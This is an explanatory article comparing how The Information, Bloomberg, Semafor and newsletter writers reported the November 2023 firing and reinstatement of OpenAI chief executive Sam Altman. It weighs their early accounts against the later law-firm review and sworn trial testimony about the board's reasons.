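# How The Information, Bloomberg, Semafor and newsletter writers reported the 2023 OpenAI board crisis

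## The firing of Sam Altman and what is now known about the reasons

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a short public statement that gave no example of anything he had done wrong. By the following Tuesday night Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were losing their seats.

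The board gave no fuller account that week, so the public relied on journalists with confidential sources. The Information, a subscription news site about technology, and the financial news agency Bloomberg followed the negotiations closely. The news site Semafor, the newsletters Platformer and Big Technology, and the New York Times podcast Hard Fork added their own reporting and interpretation. Accounts differed over why the board had acted, and some reports traced the firing to Q*, a research project said to have alarmed staff. Hardly anyone outside the company could check these claims at the time. Since then, a law firm has reviewed the affair, and several people involved have testified under oath.

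### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the smarter-than-human AI its researchers aim to build, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a structure that could raise money from investors, but the non-profit's board kept control. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

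Sutskever and the independent directors formed a majority of the board. On the Friday they removed Altman, took the chairmanship from Brockman and appointed the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours. Over the weekend Murati tried to bring Altman back while the directors looked for another chief executive. They talked briefly with the rival company Anthropic about a merger, and late on Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

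On Monday Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a public letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the firing. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

### What the company said, and what it left open

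OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for the firing in its announcement on the Friday. After "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI did not specify what he had been less than candid about.

The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ruled out malfeasance in a memo to staff, along with anything to do with the company's finances, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He described a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. After taking over, Shear wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety and that its reasoning was completely different, but he did not say what it was.

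A reader of all three texts would have learned that the directors distrusted Altman, but not why. Few people could have explained the reasons. Sutskever later testified that he made the case against Altman in a memo meant only for the independent directors. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI beforehand, except probably Murati. Employees and investors had strong motives to talk to reporters that week, but most of them could have known little first-hand about the board's reasons.

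Most of the reasons that circulated for Altman's firing fall into three groups. The first is that the board fired him because of a dangerous research discovery. The second is that it fired him for developing or selling AI too fast. The third is that it no longer believed what he told it, including what he said about safety procedures.

The speed and trust explanations are easy to confuse. A director who was angry about the launch of ChatGPT might have objected to the launch itself, which would fit the speed explanation, or to hearing about it from strangers, which would fit the trust explanation. A source who knew of the anger only second-hand could pass on the wrong version in good faith. Sutskever recalled a meeting after the firing at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and Toner answered, in substance, that even the company's destruction would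 be consistent with its mission. That exchange was about what to do after the firing and is weak evidence of the reasons for it, but anyone who heard of it might have concluded that the board wanted to slow AI down.

### The law firm's review

In December 2023 the new board's special committee, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

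WilmerHale found that the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down. It also found that the decision was not driven by concerns about "product safety or security", the pace of OpenAI's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. On its face, this is strong evidence against the theory that the board fired Altman because OpenAI was moving too fast, and it makes it unlikely that a research breakthrough prompted the firing.

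WilmerHale's review concluded that the old board's November statement accurately described its decision and rationales, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. The firm was more critical of how they had acted: on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. This fits poorly with the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

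OpenAI kept the report private, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot see the evidence behind these findings. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board as part of the settlement that restored Altman. Sutskever later testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. The summary is good evidence that trust had collapsed, but OpenAI published no finding on whether Altman had misled anyone.

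### The directors' own accounts

Toner gave the first detailed public account from the old board in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that Altman had withheld information from the directors for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. According to Toner, the board learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried the company's name, and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Toner also said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she published a paper critical of OpenAI. By then, she said, the directors were already talking seriously about firing him.

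Fortune (2024) observed that Toner's remarks, taken alone, could be read as the bitterness of someone who had plotted against Altman and lost, but gave them more weight because Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had just accused the company of letting safety take "a backseat to shiny products". Leike's complaint supports Toner's less than it appears to, because his was about priorities and hers was about honesty.

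Much stronger evidence came from a 2024 lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning the non-profit mission. The firing was a side issue, but Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to try to show that Altman could not be believed.

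Sutskever confirmed under oath on 1 October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. It began by alleging that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. One of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him to collect screenshots after hearing his concerns in conversation. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear". He thought Altman should be fired and had been considering it for at least a year, waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. This timetable is hard to reconcile with any explanation that depends on a sudden event in November 2023.

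The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. In video testimony, Toner again declined to name a decisive incident, saying, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. The Daily Journal reported that she also repeated that the directors had found out about ChatGPT through social media. Shivon Zilis, another former director, remembered the board voicing "extreme concern" that it had received no communication about the release. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but she and Toner agree on this point.

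McCauley's recorded testimony was similar. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that OpenAI's senior leaders had brought to the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She added that the directors had begun to doubt whether they were meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

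Murati's evidence is the most awkward for both sides. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she describes Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and as sometimes deceptive with her. Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully, because she feared the company would fall apart. Sutskever said at the trial that he changed sides for a similar reason, signing the employees' letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. He had not taken back the memo, however. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him in the deposition whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one of the memo's allegations, he said no.

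### Where safety came into it

WilmerHale ruled out product safety as a reason for the firing, and Shear denied that a specific disagreement about safety had caused it. But the directors had complained about safety procedures. The clearest example involves GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety committee that had to approve new features. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest by the education company DeepLearning.AI of an account by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's consent and that Altman did not tell the directors. A later New Yorker investigation tells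 much the same story about the approvals. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the most controversial features had not been approved.

A director could think the GPT-4 features were safe and still conclude that she could not rely on the chief executive's word about whether anyone had checked. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on non-profit governance, made the same point about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. He said that if Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe.

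On this reading, WilmerHale's finding is compatible with the directors' testimony, because the dispute was about candour and the directors thought Altman had been less than candid about safety procedures, among other things. Shear's denial also fits. Lightcap's memo is harder to reconcile, since it ruled out anything related to safety practices, but he was not on the board. Sutskever was, and he told the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", as Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported.

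### How much of it is first-hand

Sutskever's memo is in some ways the weakest document in the case, though it looks like the strongest. He testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. In the memo, he claimed that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to the other executives the memo named as witnesses, and knew of no other director who had. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

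Sutskever had written that Altman lied to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the safety board. Under questioning, he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati, however, knew firsthand what Altman had told her. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe him. Her testimony strengthens the allegation but does not add a second witness, because she was Sutskever's source.

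For Toner and McCauley, the case for the trust explanation does not depend entirely on Murati, because the board had dealt directly with the launch of ChatGPT and the GPT-4 approvals. But Toner had her own quarrel with Altman, who objected to her paper. Sutskever also thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to have published it, and at one point he supported asking her to leave.

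Altman denies deceiving the board. In court on 12 May 2026, he rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened the cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and that Altman replied "I believe so". Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that six days later the jury found that Musk had sued too late, that the judge dismissed the case without ruling on its merits, and that Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

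## The Information and Bloomberg on the firing and the negotiations

The Information sells subscriptions to news and data about technology companies, including their organization charts. Bloomberg lets other outlets, such as Fortune, republish its stories. Both relied on unnamed sources that week. Their reporting was mostly right about events, such as who had resigned and who had been named CEO, but weaker on why the board had acted.

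### The first explanations

On the evening of the firing, Jon Victor, Stephanie Palazzolo, Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati published *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'* in The Information. They cited "people with knowledge of the situation" and a transcript of the all-hands meeting OpenAI held after the announcement. They reported that employees had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. At the meeting, at least two people asked Sutskever whether the firing amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover".

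The transcript is good evidence that employees asked those questions, but much weaker evidence of the board's motives. The reporters wrote that, to some employees, the question implied that Sutskever may have felt Altman was commercialising the software too quickly, at the expense of safety. Those employees were interpreting their colleagues' questions, and their impression concerned only one of the four directors. The Information's short briefing that evening was headlined "OpenAI Leaders Split on AI 'Safety' Before Ousting Altman", and the line beneath suggested that the divisions "could explain" his departure. The briefing thus attributed the employees' disagreement to leaders and presented it as a possible cause. Each sentence was hedged, but a hurried reader would have concluded that Altman was fired for moving too quickly, an explanation that Shear and WilmerHale later contradicted.

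Victor and Efrati next reported in The Information, citing several people, that three senior researchers had resigned on the Friday night. They were Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* also reported that several senior researchers had left that day. Victor and Efrati read the departures as a sign of disappointment at Altman's removal, which is plausible. They also read them as evidence of long-running divisions over safety, which is less plausible because the head of a risk team would be unlikely to resign in protest if the board had fired Altman for neglecting safety. Pachocki's resignation may have had more to do with management, since Sutskever's memo accused Altman of telling him and Pachocki conflicting things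 about how the company would be run.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (17 November 2023) more directly linked the firing to disagreement over speed. It relied on one "person with direct knowledge of the matter", who said Altman had clashed with directors, above all Sutskever, over how quickly to develop generative AI, how to sell it and how to limit its harms. Bloomberg also reported that Sutskever had lost some of his responsibilities about a month earlier, then appealed to the board and won over some members, including Toner.

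The Japan Times carried what appears to be an early version of this story, and the wording confirms that it was Bloomberg's. A sentence about Altman's fundraising in the Middle East recurs almost unchanged in the 17 November text, and Bloomberg reused the list of disagreements two days later. Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Boardroom Coup Leads to Ouster of an AI Champion* (2023) carries the opening of the fuller version. The early version described its source on the dispute only as "familiar with the matter". For the fuller version, the reporters had either found someone better placed or described the same person in stronger terms. Both versions relied on a single person for their account of the dispute.

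Bloomberg's source was right about Sutskever's role. According to trial notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field of The Verge, Toner testified that the firing began when Sutskever reached out with serious concerns about Altman. But she said the concerns were about honesty and candour. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so his loss of responsibilities in October cannot have prompted the idea. Bloomberg introduced Murati only as Altman's replacement and did not indicate that she had supplied much of the case against him.

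Three weeks later, on 8 December, Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) gave a different account, citing multiple people familiar with the board's thinking. They described months of worry about Altman's manoeuvring and a perceived lack of transparency, and the account no longer mentioned the quarrel over speed. They said that Altman misrepresented directors' views to one another while he was trying to remove Toner. He told some directors that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", a characterisation McCauley resisted. During the talks on his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views, but the board feared that people would think this incident was the only reason for the firing. OpenAI replied that the account of these conversations "significantly differs from Sam's recollection".

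This is the trust explanation, which the directors' sworn testimony later supported. The New Yorker and the New York Times had already reported some of the conversations, but Bloomberg now had several sources who knew the directors' thinking. In November it had one source, who described a dispute.

### The chip venture

Bloomberg's story on the first night also mentioned Altman's outside business plans. *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (Ludlow and Vance, 2023) gave the details on 19 November. People familiar with the matter said that Altman had been trying in the weeks before the firing to raise billions of dollars for a company codenamed Tigris. It would make specialised AI chips to compete with Nvidia, the dominant supplier, and to lower OpenAI's running costs. Altman also wanted money for a hardware device he was developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. He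 had talked to SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Mubadala, among others. The chip company did not yet exist, and the talks were at an early stage.

OpenAI was meanwhile arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. One person said SoftBank and others had hoped to buy but were on a waiting list for a later deal. Two people said Altman urged investors to consider his new ventures in the meantime. A director who learned of this could reasonably have worried about a conflict of interest.

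The evidence for the fundraising itself is strong. In January 2024, Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* that Altman was still seeking billions for the chip venture and by then hoped to build a network of factories.

Bloomberg was less consistent about how the venture related to the firing. The early version said Altman's ambitions "may have also played a role". The fuller version said Sutskever and his allies on the board "chafed" at Altman raising money off OpenAI's name and worried that the new businesses might not share its governance model. By 19 November, Bloomberg said only that the side ventures had "added complexity" to a strained relationship. The strongest of these claims seems to come from the person who knew about the investment proposal, who may not have known what the directors thought of it. The nearest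 parallels in former directors' own accounts concern other ventures. Toner complained about the OpenAI Startup Fund, and Zilis testified that she had worried about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested.

### Murati's plan and Shear's appointment

By Saturday afternoon, The Information was reporting that investors wanted Altman reinstated. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*, noted the next morning that Bloomberg had named Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global among those investors. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account of the talks for Bloomberg on Sunday afternoon, in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*. Altman was open to returning but wanted the directors gone. People familiar with the negotiations said the directors had agreed in principle to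 step down but would not do so officially.

That evening Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Murati Aims to Re-Hire Altman, Brockman After Exits* reported that Murati planned to rehire Altman and Brockman in roles still to be settled. It cited "people with direct knowledge of the matter", who said she was negotiating with D'Angelo, who was representing the board. According to *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023), The Information reported minutes later that Sutskever had told staff that Shear would take over and Altman would not return. Axios confirmed the appointment through its own source, and Shear announced it himself that night.

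Text messages shown at the 2026 trial confirm that Bloomberg was right about Murati's intention. Field describes them in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Altman asked Murati whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. But she told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive "in place tonight", and that it would not be her. She called her replacement "rando twitch guy". Field places part of the exchange at about 2:30am on Monday, hours after Fortune had named Shear, so that time is probably from another time zone.

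An interim chief executive can plan to hire people, but the board can replace her before she does. People close to Murati could describe her plan accurately without knowing what the directors would do next, and a reader who saw "CEO plans to rehire Altman" would naturally have expected him back. Bloomberg's headline mentioned only Murati's plan, but the story also cited a person with direct knowledge of the board's search, who said that directors had contacted at least two prominent technology executives about the job. It warned that Altman's eventual role, if any, was unclear. The Verge's *The deal to bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (2023) concluded from the full report that the deal was "going sideways".

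The Information's report on Shear had a similar weakness. It accurately relayed what Sutskever told staff, including that Altman would not return, but Altman returned two days later.

### The approach to Anthropic

On Monday 20 November Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a potential merger. One "person with direct knowledge" said the approach was part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Amodei had quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. Palazzolo wrote that it was not clear whether the merger proposal had led to serious discussion.

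Reuters soon supported the story with *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, in which Dastin and Dugar credited The Information and cited two people briefed on the matter, who said Amodei had declined both the job and the merger. In a newsletter the next day in The Information, Palazzolo wrote that the idea "didn't get very far". She said the board had approached four executives about the job: Amodei, Shear, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman and Alex Wang of Scale AI. She inferred that Amodei would have made some sense as a choice because he had left OpenAI over fears that it was commercialising too quickly, an inference that relied on the explanation that the board fired Altman for moving too fast.

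Sutskever gave a more detailed account under oath in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He remembered a proposal, on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said Toner told the directors about it on a board call, and they then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. He recalled Anthropic "expressing their excitement" and also raising practical challenges. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he said the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. According to him, the discussions lasted "extremely briefly" and ended because of obstacles Anthropic had raised, though he did not know what they were.

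His testimony confirms the main points of Palazzolo's report. There was a merger proposal, it would have put Anthropic's leadership in charge, and it was quickly abandoned. It also partly answers the question she left open, since the two sides did hold a call. The accounts differ on Anthropic's attitude. A reader in 2023 would have pictured Amodei turning the board away, whereas Sutskever remembered Anthropic being interested until practical difficulties got in the way. Both accounts can be true, because Amodei could have refused to leave Anthropic for OpenAI but still been interested in a merger, which would not have required him to leave. Or the excitement Sutskever recalled almost two years later may have been little more than courtesy.

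It is still unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic made the first approach. Palazzolo's source and those of Reuters said it was OpenAI's board. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. After the transcript became public, Toner wrote a post denying that she had made the call happen and disputing his recollection that the other directors had supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes the post. Neither Toner nor Sutskever is a disinterested witness. The three anonymous sources in 2023 gave a clearer answer than the sworn testimony about who made the approach, but they may have been repeating one version of events.

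Later coverage made more of the excitement than Sutskever had. Rocket Drew's November 2025 follow-up for The Information opened with Anthropic having "initially" expressed excitement. Sutskever had mentioned the excitement and the practical challenges in the same answer, without saying that one came before the other. Marketing AI Institute wrote that the deposition showed "just how close" the companies had come to merging, which is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's statement that the talks were extremely brief.

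### The terms of Altman's return

On 21 November Bloomberg's *Sam Altman, OpenAI Board Open Talks to Negotiate His Possible Return* (2023) reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that Altman was negotiating his return with Shear and at least one director, D'Angelo. The deal came that night. Some of the details are doubtful. Several people told Bloomberg that the directors had largely refused to engage with Altman until Monday, but in messages to Murati that began on Sunday evening, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration" and that he had told D'Angelo it would not work. Bloomberg also reported that Shear had been "left in the dark" about the firing and would leave unless the board explained itself in writing, but Shear had posted that he checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. Perhaps the directors had told him enough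 to rule out a safety dispute but had not given him a full account.

The Information then reported that Altman and Brockman had conceded their board seats and that Altman had accepted an internal inquiry into the behaviour the directors held against him, as *OpenAI announces major organizational shift* noted at 10:40pm Pacific time. Both points were correct. Neither man was on the new board, which hired WilmerHale to conduct the inquiry. Altman was off the board for less than four months before OpenAI (2024) announced on 8 March that he was rejoining. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that Brockman was rejoining too, but OpenAI's announcement named only Altman.

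Bloomberg's first report on the new board was too certain. On 19 November, Chang and colleagues cited several people in writing that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, "will be on the new board", though nobody had yet reached a deal. Two days later Bloomberg wrote only that he "could" serve. Taylor did become chairman. Neither story mentioned Larry Summers. Altman did not propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo until the evening of 21 November, in a text thread with Microsoft executives that GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes. The Information had reported that Microsoft was eyeing a seat for itself, according to Capital Brief's *Altman will not return to OpenAI, Emmett Shear to be interim CEO*, while Chang and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the company would take one. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has since said that Microsoft did not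 want a seat, though the thread shows him and his colleagues vetting candidates at Altman's invitation.

Bloomberg also named three women in connection with the board: Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo; the philanthropist Laurene Powell Jobs; and Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state. Other outlets interpreted this in opposite ways. Fortune (2023) presented the three as possible additions, while *Prominent Women in Tech Say They Don't Want to Join OpenAI's All-Male Board* described them as people OpenAI had already considered and passed over. None of them was among the directors OpenAI added in March 2024, who were Fidji Simo of Instacart; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested in the text thread.

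## Semafor, Platformer, Hard Fork and Big Technology

Semafor's reporters label their opinions. A story by Reed Albergotti, the site's technology editor, usually opens with a section headed "The Scoop" and gives his own judgement later under "Reed's view". Casey Newton, who founded the newsletter Platformer, and Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, mix reporting and argument more freely. During the crisis all three published less exclusive news than The Information or Bloomberg and focused more on what the firing meant.

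### The venture fund and Microsoft's money

On the evening of the firing, Semafor's *Sam Altman was raising a VC fund when OpenAI fired him* (2023) cited one "person familiar with the matter", who said the new fund would focus on "hard tech". Fortune (2023) credited the news to Albergotti. Semafor added that founders in group chats and private conversations had been questioning Altman's network of investments and wondering about financial connections that were not publicly known. It said it was unclear whether the investments were related to the firing. That was more careful than Bloomberg, which suggested the same night that Altman's outside ambitions might have played a role. Still, Semafor's readers would probably have connected the gossip to the firing, because one short article covered both.

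A month later, *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) gave Semafor's report some documentary support. Mathews used public filings and records obtained under freedom of information law to show that Altman's firm, Hydrazine Capital, had launched a fourth fund in March 2023, and that the university's endowment had put in $75 million before the end of June. This may not be the fund Semafor's source meant, because Semafor described Altman as still raising money in November, and the endowment, which had already paid, said it was the only outside investor. Mathews could not establish what the fund would invest in. An OpenAI spokeswoman told her that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments". Toner later disputed his openness about a different vehicle, the OpenAI Startup Fund.

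On 18 November, the day after the firing, *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) cited people familiar with the agreement, who said that much of the money would come in instalments of cloud computing rather than cash. Albergotti concluded that Microsoft had significant leverage over OpenAI. Investors had no formal power over who ran the company, but OpenAI had to listen to Microsoft because it trained its models on Microsoft's computers and had yet to receive most of Microsoft's money.

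### Reid Hoffman and the size of the board

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Dastin's Reuters report at the time, *OpenAI’s long-time backer Reid Hoffman leaves board*, gave Hoffman's public reasons. His venture firm, Greylock, was backing companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, and he had co-founded Inflection AI, which was working on similar technology.

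Albergotti (2023) gave a less amicable account on 19 November in *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board*. People familiar with the situation said Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and had been adamant about it. One of them said Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people the company was largely created to help its other co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment, and Altman did not respond. The two accounts are compatible, since Hoffman could have had a real conflict of interest and still resented being told to leave over it.

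Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman from Texas, also left that year, and the board shrank from nine members to six. Albergotti suggested that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop the firing, and that the smaller board put Altman at a disadvantage. The second point is stronger, because Sutskever and the independent directors had four votes, a majority on a board of six or seven. If Hoffman alone had stayed, he would have had to persuade one of them to change sides. On the old board of nine, they would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. They might have found one, since Zilis has testified to the board's concern about the launch of ChatGPT, but Sutskever evidently thought the numbers mattered, since he had waited for a majority that was not obviously friendly with Altman. If Albergotti's sources were right, Altman had helped create that majority by insisting that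 Hoffman leave.

Several people also told Albergotti that Altman had been trying to add directors in recent months. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison summarised a New York Times report that the directors had been fighting for over a year, notably about who should replace members who had left, which explains why Altman had not succeeded.

In the opinion part of the story, Albergotti argued that a start-up is better off with an experienced director who appears to have a conflict of interest than with an inexperienced board. He wrote that Hoffman had little to gain from sabotaging OpenAI, because Inflection's failure would not have hurt his fortune or reputation, and that he knew how to settle a management dispute. Sutskever's later description of the board as inexperienced supports this argument. Albergotti also counted in Hoffman's favour his belief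 that AI can help people, unlike directors who feared it could threaten humanity. That is a reason for Altman to have wanted him on the board, but less obviously a reason for a non-profit whose directors were supposed to guard against the dangers of AI. Hoffman himself has offered no alternative history. International Business Times UK's *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure Why The Board Fired* reports that he later told a Wired conference he still had no idea why the board had acted.

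### Profit against mission

Albergotti was much less guarded in conversation than in print. In *Why OpenAI’s board fired CEO Sam Altman* (2023), an interview published on 21 November by the American radio programme Marketplace, he said the disagreement "was really around AI safety". By his account, Altman was the driving force behind selling the technology, and others thought it might one day threaten humanity. When the presenter asked whether Altman had paid too much attention to business and too little to the technology's implications, Albergotti replied, "That is definitely the thing that got him ousted."

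He based this on his own conversations and other outlets' reporting, and acknowledged that he had not spoken to the directors since the firing. He gave examples of friction inside the company. Some staff had doubted that ChatGPT was ready for release, and some thought it almost irresponsible to let anyone build and distribute a custom chatbot through the "GPT store" that OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier. He also pointed to the employees' letter, which accused the directors of being willing to let the company collapse, and took this as a sign that they were taking a sincere moral stand. But the remark behind that accusation came after the firing and had little bearing on the reasons for it.

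He also told Marketplace that, barring some unknown factor, "there really is no long-term future for OpenAI at this point", because the staff would follow Altman to Microsoft or investors would stop funding it. The forecast was reasonable given the belief, shared by Marketplace's presenter, that Altman had already gone to Microsoft, but Altman was still bargaining with D'Angelo and agreed to return to OpenAI that night.

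Eight days later Semafor published a report that contradicted its editor's explanation. A person familiar with the negotiations said the board had not fired Altman over the risks of OpenAI's technology and had not been worried about the pace of its progress. One of Semafor's sources said Altman's lack of candour had made it impossible for the directors to uphold the mission. Under this trust explanation, a dispute about honesty could also be a dispute about the mission. The source may have learned of the board's motives second-hand, but the former directors later said much the same under oath.

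Most of Semafor's report was about the staff, and it included details that their public show of unity had hidden. Some employees had started looking for jobs at rival companies even after it was clear that Altman would return, and the AI company Cohere had received several inquiries. A senior employee was glad to have Altman back but said the staff were "still in the dark about a lot of things". Managers had repeatedly told staff that the dispute was not mainly about safety, but had not told them what it was about. During the crisis the company had also locked the research team's laptops because it feared that people would copy its code. Nearly everyone had signed the employees' letter, but evidently some signers did not understand the firing or feel secure about what came next.

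### Newton's case for and against the board

Less than two months before the firing, on stage at the Code Conference, Newton asked Toner, one of the directors, whether she would really use the board's power to stop OpenAI from building AGI, and she demurred. When he emailed her during the crisis, she declined to comment.

In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published on Monday 20 November, Newton admitted that he did not know why the board had fired Altman. Lightcap had ruled out malfeasance and Shear had ruled out a safety dispute. Newton thought the effect was "to all but exonerate Altman", and that the directors' silence had made Altman the hero of the story.

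Newton then defended the board's purpose, though not its conduct. OpenAI's founders had considered a government project and a venture-backed start-up, but chose a non-profit because they did not want a single profit-seeking company to control superintelligence. Toner and McCauley had worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with the money available and was an early funder of research into AI's long-term consequences. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had ruined the movement's reputation, but Newton thought its members had been right about AI. He argued that the models were improving exponentially and that it made sense to plan for the worst. He wrote that questions about bioweapons or cybercrime can be a nuisance to a company trying to launch products, but can feel like the only ones worth asking at a non-profit.

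Newton compared OpenAI's recent conduct with that standard. He cited a report in The Atlantic that the company had launched ChatGPT more because it feared Anthropic was about to release a chatbot than because it was confident ChatGPT would benefit society. OpenAI had also just introduced customised chatbots, a step towards AI agents, and this reportedly infuriated Sutskever. Altman was also working on the eyeball-scanning cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, the venture fund that Semafor had reported and the chip company that Bloomberg had reported. Newton saw an obvious conflict in the chip company, because the head of an organisation meant to develop AI cautiously was trying to start a business that might speed up AI development.

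Newton still concluded that the board was responsible for OpenAI as an institution as well as for its mission, and that as steward of the institution "it failed entirely". He thought Altman was too popular for the directors to win a fight with him, even if they had explained themselves well. He doubted that OpenAI could now raise the money it needed, and quoted a former employee who called it "a money incinerator". He ended by saying the directors had got almost everything wrong but "were right to worry about the terms on which we build the future".

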